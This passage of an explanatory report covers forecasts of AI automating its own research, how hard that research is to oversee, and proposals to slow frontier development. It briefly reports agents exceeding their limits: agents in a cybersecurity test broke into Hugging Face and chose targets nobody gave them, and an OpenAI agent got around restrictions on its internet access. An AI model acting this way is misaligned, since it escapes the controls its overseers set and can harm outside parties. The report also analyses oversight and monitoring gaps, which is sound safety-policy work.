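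Two forecasts from spring 2026 are for nearly the same event. Clark put the probability at about 60% by the end of 2028, while another forecaster had just doubled his estimate for full automation of AI research by that date to 30%, according to daily.dev's *Import AI 453*. Clark works for a company that benefits if investors expect rapid progress. Lermen (2026) advises keeping that incentive in mind when reading AI companies' public statements, though Clark also sees research that outsiders don't.

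### The extrapolation behind 2027

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's central figures give the same result. They put total progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate and attribute 80% of the increase to AI, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72.

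Their simplest extrapolation has four steps:

1. Estimate how good the best AI's research taste was in September 2026, on a scale based on human researchers.
2. Estimate how fast it is improving, given the recent pace of AI progress.
3. Set the finishing line at AI that can do all the coding and has the judgement of the best human researcher.
4. Extend the trend in a straight line, without any further acceleration, until it reaches the finishing line.

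The calculation gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in its inputs. One version gives a 65% chance by the end of 2027.

July is ten months after the starting point, which allows a rough estimate of how the date would change under other assumptions. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gets a pace of 1.4 times the old one when he treats part of the recent gain as a one-time jump from a larger training run.

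| Pace of progress | Finishing line as assumed | Finishing line twice as far away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times the old pace | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 1.4 times the old pace | November 2027 | December 2028 |
| The old pace | April 2028 | November 2029 |

How far AI still has to improve matters at least as much as how fast it is improving, and is harder to measure. Nobody has a validated scale of research taste that runs up to the best human researcher. If directing a company's research required a tenfold improvement, AI would reach that level in 10 months at the three-month doubling time that *TasteVal* found for efficiency, but in four years at the 14.6-month doubling time it found for quality. Even the three-month figure is uncertain, with an interval of 1.7 to five months.

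Older forecasts based on time horizons have the same weakness. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by August 2029 if its horizon doubled every 170 days. The date moves to mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and to October 2027 if it doubles every three. For year-long tasks, the date is April 2031 with a 170-day doubling time and September 2028 with a three-month one.

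Lifland and colleagues also tried other methods. Extending the growth in researchers' self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027. A third method, based on how much each additional point on the capabilities index helps researchers, gives July or December 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods appear to rely on data from one company over about a year. If Anthropic's recent pace was a temporary burst, they would all give dates that are too early.

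The group's full model also includes the effect of automation on later progress. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up factor of only 1.2 in May.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of this model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. Either the model or the new estimate could be wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. A forecaster who started at 4% should then raise the probability only to 25%. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model was wrong but could not establish why. Their conclusion is reasonable given the other evidence of acceleration.

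Their forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance that a slowdown delays it past 2027, the overall chance is 45%. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

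### How little two figures settle

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Many curves pass through those two figures. If the first was 1%, they give the following dates:

| Assumed curve | Claude leads 90% of the work |
|---|---|
| Growth by a constant percentage each month | October 2026 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% | Early 2027 |
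| Straight line | November 2027 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 50% | Never |

Constant percentage growth can't last, since it would soon take the share past 100%. The two figures aren't enough to determine which of the other three curves is right. Even for a single curve, the date depends on the exact value behind "under 1%". If it was 0.1%, the S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% would reach 90% in November 2026.

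According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The forecast of near-full automation requires an extra assumption, because a person still supervises the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's figure for work with no human involved was zero, so there is no growth rate to extrapolate.

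### The case for a later date

People who expect full automation to take longer can point first to the gap between AI's coding ability and its judgement. Clark himself said in May that AI had not yet produced a new paradigm such as the transformer, although he thinks most AI research is ordinary engineering, like debugging and adjusting settings. How soon AI can take over the research therefore depends partly on whether progress comes mainly from many small improvements or from a few large ideas.

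Agents perform nearly as well as people on tasks that someone else has defined. In *Import AI 481*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks in which agents choose the data, the network design and the training method. With $200 to spend per task, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the average score by 58.8 points, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher. With $10, the figures were 45.4 and 56. The agent gained more from the larger budget than the person did, but people had still chosen the tasks and written the tests.

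Recent results in mathematics are the best evidence that AI can have important ideas. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and a proof-checking program accepted it. This makes it hard to argue that AI only recombines known methods. But people had posed the question and a program could check every step of the answer, whereas a company choosing between two expensive research programmes has neither advantage.

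Even if judgement improves steadily, the last tasks may take a long time to automate. In August 2026 people still led 74% of Anthropic's research. If that share halved every six months, Claude would lead more than 90% of the work by early 2028, but people's share would not fall below 1% until September 2029. The remaining tasks may also be harder than the earlier ones, which would slow the halving. Self-driving cars had this problem. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but handling every rare situation without a person proved much harder than driving on ordinary roads.

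Mistakes in AI research are less serious than mistakes in driving, because a failed experiment usually costs only money. A company could therefore let AI do research alone long before it was as reliable as a driver must be. This argument is weaker for the largest training runs, where a mistake can waste months of computing.

Limits on computing and data might also appear only after a period of rapid progress, as the earlier calculations with different elasticities showed. Redwood Research expected in 2025 that growth in computing would probably start to slow around 2029. If AI has not automated research by then, current trends will no longer be a reliable basis for forecasts, and full automation could take much longer. A forecaster can therefore see a high chance of full automation within the next two years and still allow for a delay of decades.

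### The record of past forecasts

Predictions of full automation have often been much too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. More recent forecasters give probabilities instead of a single date, which makes their record harder to judge.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027. They later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year, not their median. For example, if a forecaster gave 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% each to 2029 and 2030, 2027 would be the most likely year, but the cumulative chance would not pass 50% until 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

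In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By April 2026, his median for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group's dates moved only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months later, Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

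The forecasters were right to change their minds when the evidence changed. But their predicted date moved by three years in three months, and it could move that much again, in either direction.

Sceptics have often been wrong too. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the later dates as a sign that the original scenario had never had a sound basis, and predicted that human-level AI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. His prediction could still prove correct, since the term runs until January 2029, but the forecasters he cited have now moved their dates back to 2027. Ryan Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong to expect so little speed-up in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

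Sceptics have mostly erred by underestimating benchmark scores and how much AI can help with research, and optimists by expecting AI to work without people too soon. The AI Futures Project's check of *AI 2027* partly fits this pattern. According to Second Thoughts, the project found at one point that AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level but the AI-driven speed-up was at only 17%. METR's later estimate would put the speed-up five months ahead of the same scenario. Either the speed-up rose very quickly or the two estimates measure it differently.

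Greenblatt's scepticism about full automation has held up better so far. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he tried to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 testable and judged it unlikely. By early December 2026, no company had shown such a system.

### Which forms are near

Assisted research is already present. Agents write most of Anthropic's code, and the dispute is about how much faster this makes the company's research.

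AI already leads some research projects, and this is likely to become common at the leading AI developers within two years. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude leads about a quarter of the company's work, and OpenAI's agents succeed at longer research tasks far more often than they did in March. AI-led research can spread before AI is reliable enough to work alone, because people can discard failed projects. It will probably spread fastest where a test can easily identify the failures.

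Whether AI research will be fully automated within two years is disputed. Full automation is a realistic possibility by the end of 2028, and 2027 can't be ruled out, but the evidence doesn't make 2027 the most likely date. The extrapolations that point to 2027 rely on a short period at one company, and it is uncertain what level of ability full automation would require. OpenAI's agents still fail at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and nobody has shown that AI can choose a company's research direction well. For full automation to take several decades, though, the recent improvement in these skills would have to slow sharply.

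Whether AI could keep accelerating its own software progress on existing chips is also disputed. Such acceleration is less likely by any given date than full automation, because AI could do all the research and still face falling returns or a shortage of computing power for experiments. For example, if there is a 50% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it would then set off lasting acceleration, the chance of both is 25%.

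The hardware and revenue loop already operates with people in it, since AI sales pay for chips that AI helps to design. A loop without people is still far off, because AI would have to build and run chip factories, power stations and the machines that supply them. Even a superhuman AI researcher would start with the factories and robots that people had already built.

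## What happens to human oversight, and can the pace be limited?

If AI takes over most of AI research, people will have to supervise work they no longer do themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Since then its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a legal limit on how soon a new model may help build the next one.

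### Why automated research is hard to supervise

Agents can produce more work than people have time to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at half a minute each would take one person nearly 600 hours.

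Staff can check a sample, but they will often miss rare faults. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a company's training code in a week, five of which contain a serious fault, and staff read a random tenth. They have a 41% chance of seeing even one of the five. An AI reviewer could read everything but may miss the same kinds of faults as the agents.

A fault can also pass from one model to the next, because older models grade training data and score the answers of newer ones. Suppose a model gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound confident. Its successor learns to sound more confident than it should, and if that successor scores the next model's answers, the bias may grow. Staff can catch this by testing every generation on questions that people have answered, but only if they think to test for overconfidence.

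Outsiders may not see the most capable models. METR's assessment of Anthropic included three unreleased models. Anthropic publishes long risk reports, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Delaying a public release can leave outsiders even less informed if the company keeps using the model internally. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to get reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*.

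Faster progress also makes a small lead more valuable. If software efficiency doubles every six months, a company two months ahead has software 1.26 times as efficient as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's software four times as efficient. Rivals can narrow the gap by copying the leader, unless it keeps its best models and methods secret.

### Can AI help people keep up?

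AI can also speed up safety research, as Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers suggested. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Agents could search training data for hidden faults or monitor other agents around the clock. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using monitoring and well-aligned AI to keep people in control. thezvi points out that even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

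Safety research would have to speed up at least as much as the AI research it is meant to keep safe. That may be difficult because a program can measure how fast a model trains, but not whether the model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. Some safety work also takes time that faster research can't shorten. Even if both kinds of research went twice as fast, people would have half as long to notice a problem, agree on what to do and pass a law.

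Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

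### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essays

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. There is no agreed way to do this. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the lack of a mechanism confuses the debate, because opponents attack measures that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might not follow.

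Anthropic had taken a more conditional position in June, supporting a pause only if several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American reports that Anthropic used arms-control agreements as a loose model and said companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

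Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face had chosen targets nobody gave them.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed third parties would test it. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. Companies would have to wait before using a new model in research on its successors. The government could block a model whose capabilities had passed a set threshold without matching improvements in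 safety. Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are large.

### What the developers have done

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security aren't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that during the delay, the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that over 100 more people will join the dozens already moved to safety-related work. Anthropic has also paused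 the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It says it stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models in September, after an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access.

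On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They set no threshold or timetable, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the two companies' announcements.

Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's delay either. Tech Trenches points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic did disclose a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But it released two new models on 9 November, so the delay has not yet kept a product from its customers.

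### How a legal waiting period would work

Under Amodei's proposal, the developer of a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, as in Anthropic's own experiment.

Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly". Suppose it meant five points on a capabilities index, which is about two months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. A company could then release a series of versions, each a point better than the one before, and never trigger the wait. To prevent this, the law could compare each version with the last one that had completed a wait.

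The exemption would be harder to define. An agent looking for security holes in the training code may find a bug that also slows training, and fixing it makes the next model cheaper to build. The company could also use the new model to write training data for an older one and then have the older model do the research.

Someone therefore has to check how the developer uses the model. An evaluator inside the company could read a log of every job that used the model and examine a sample of the jobs labelled as safety work. Amodei suggests evaluators could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches finds no provision for anyone to check Anthropic's current 14 days or publish a log. thezvi adds that evaluators so far haven't received the full employee-like access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

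*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit that may be easier to verify. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then have to move computing power from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers or safety research. In one example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% to 19% of its computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An auditor would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, but would not have to track which model did the work.

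### What a wait would cost

Take a developer that finishes a new model every six months, and suppose that capabilities research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of *W* days, the company keeps using the old model and gets only *W*/*s* days' worth of work done. The next model is therefore late by

*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
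|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 1.8 times | 6 days | 27 days | 40 days |

The last row is close to what Anthropic's staff polls imply. Reported productivity tripled between March and October, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If that is right, the legal wait would lengthen a six-month generation to about seven months. The polls are weak evidence, though, and if each new model brought a smaller gain, the wait would delay research less.

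The company could keep selling the new model during the wait, so its main loss would come from releasing the successor later. If the successor would add $12 billion to annualised revenue, each month of delay would cost about $1 billion in sales.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much each measure would delay automation. All the figures are medians, and he stresses that they are very uncertain:

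| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back the automation of AI research by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company has better methods when training starts. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" for a company whose closest American rivals are usually no more than a few months behind. Both can be right, since a delay that barely changes when AI automates research may still matter a lot for sales.

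A wait matters more if progress speeds up. If a company went from producing a new model every six months to every month, a 14-day wait would slow it only a little, but a 90-day wait would stop each model from helping to develop others until three more had appeared. If the rule covered every improvement, a 90-day wait would allow at most four full rounds of self-improvement a year and a 60-day wait at most six, though each round could still bring a large gain. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

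### Rivals at home and in China

A company that waits voluntarily gives its rivals an advantage. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that it was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A law that applied to every leading American developer would remove most of this problem among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

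President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. He also supports talks with China and welcomed the agreement to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

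A slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and use less computing power by adopting methods that American companies have already tested. If those models and methods came later, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

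Halving its training compute would also set a company back by less than four months, if each doubling adds 4.5 points to a model's score and progress is 15 points a year. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

That lead may still be too short for the slowdown some critics want. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. A 60- to 90-day wait doesn't require such an agreement, but a slowdown lasting many years probably does.

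### Regulators and incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does propose a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects judgements to be disputed under any process, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies.

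Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that regulators would approve models they don't know how to assess, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a stronger objection to capability thresholds than to a waiting period. A regulator can enforce a 90-day wait without knowing whether a model is safe, though it would still need to judge which models must wait and when to extend the period.

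The rules could also protect the biggest companies from competition. Anthropic, which has just raised tens of billions of dollars, can afford testing, evaluators and waiting, but a company trying to reach the frontier would face similar costs with much less money. Amodei would exempt smaller companies. If the wait applied only to models significantly better than any existing one, a company catching up would not have to wait, and the rule would mostly slow the leader.

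### The political response

For now, the main limits in the United States are voluntary. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees but has no legal force, as the Associated Press reported. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that compliance has to be mandatory because a single company that abandons its promises could endanger the public.

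Lobbying by Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has made some experts doubt that he will push for such a law. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety laws. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI calls the essay very good but says that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong legislation.

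Other critics think the proposed limits are too weak even if Congress adopts them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice. If six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, as he optimistically assumes, the waits would add at most 84 days in total, and less if research continued with older models.

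Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could improve the prospects for new AI laws. But Trump can veto any bill, and Amodei's waiting period doesn't yet have a sponsor or a legal text.
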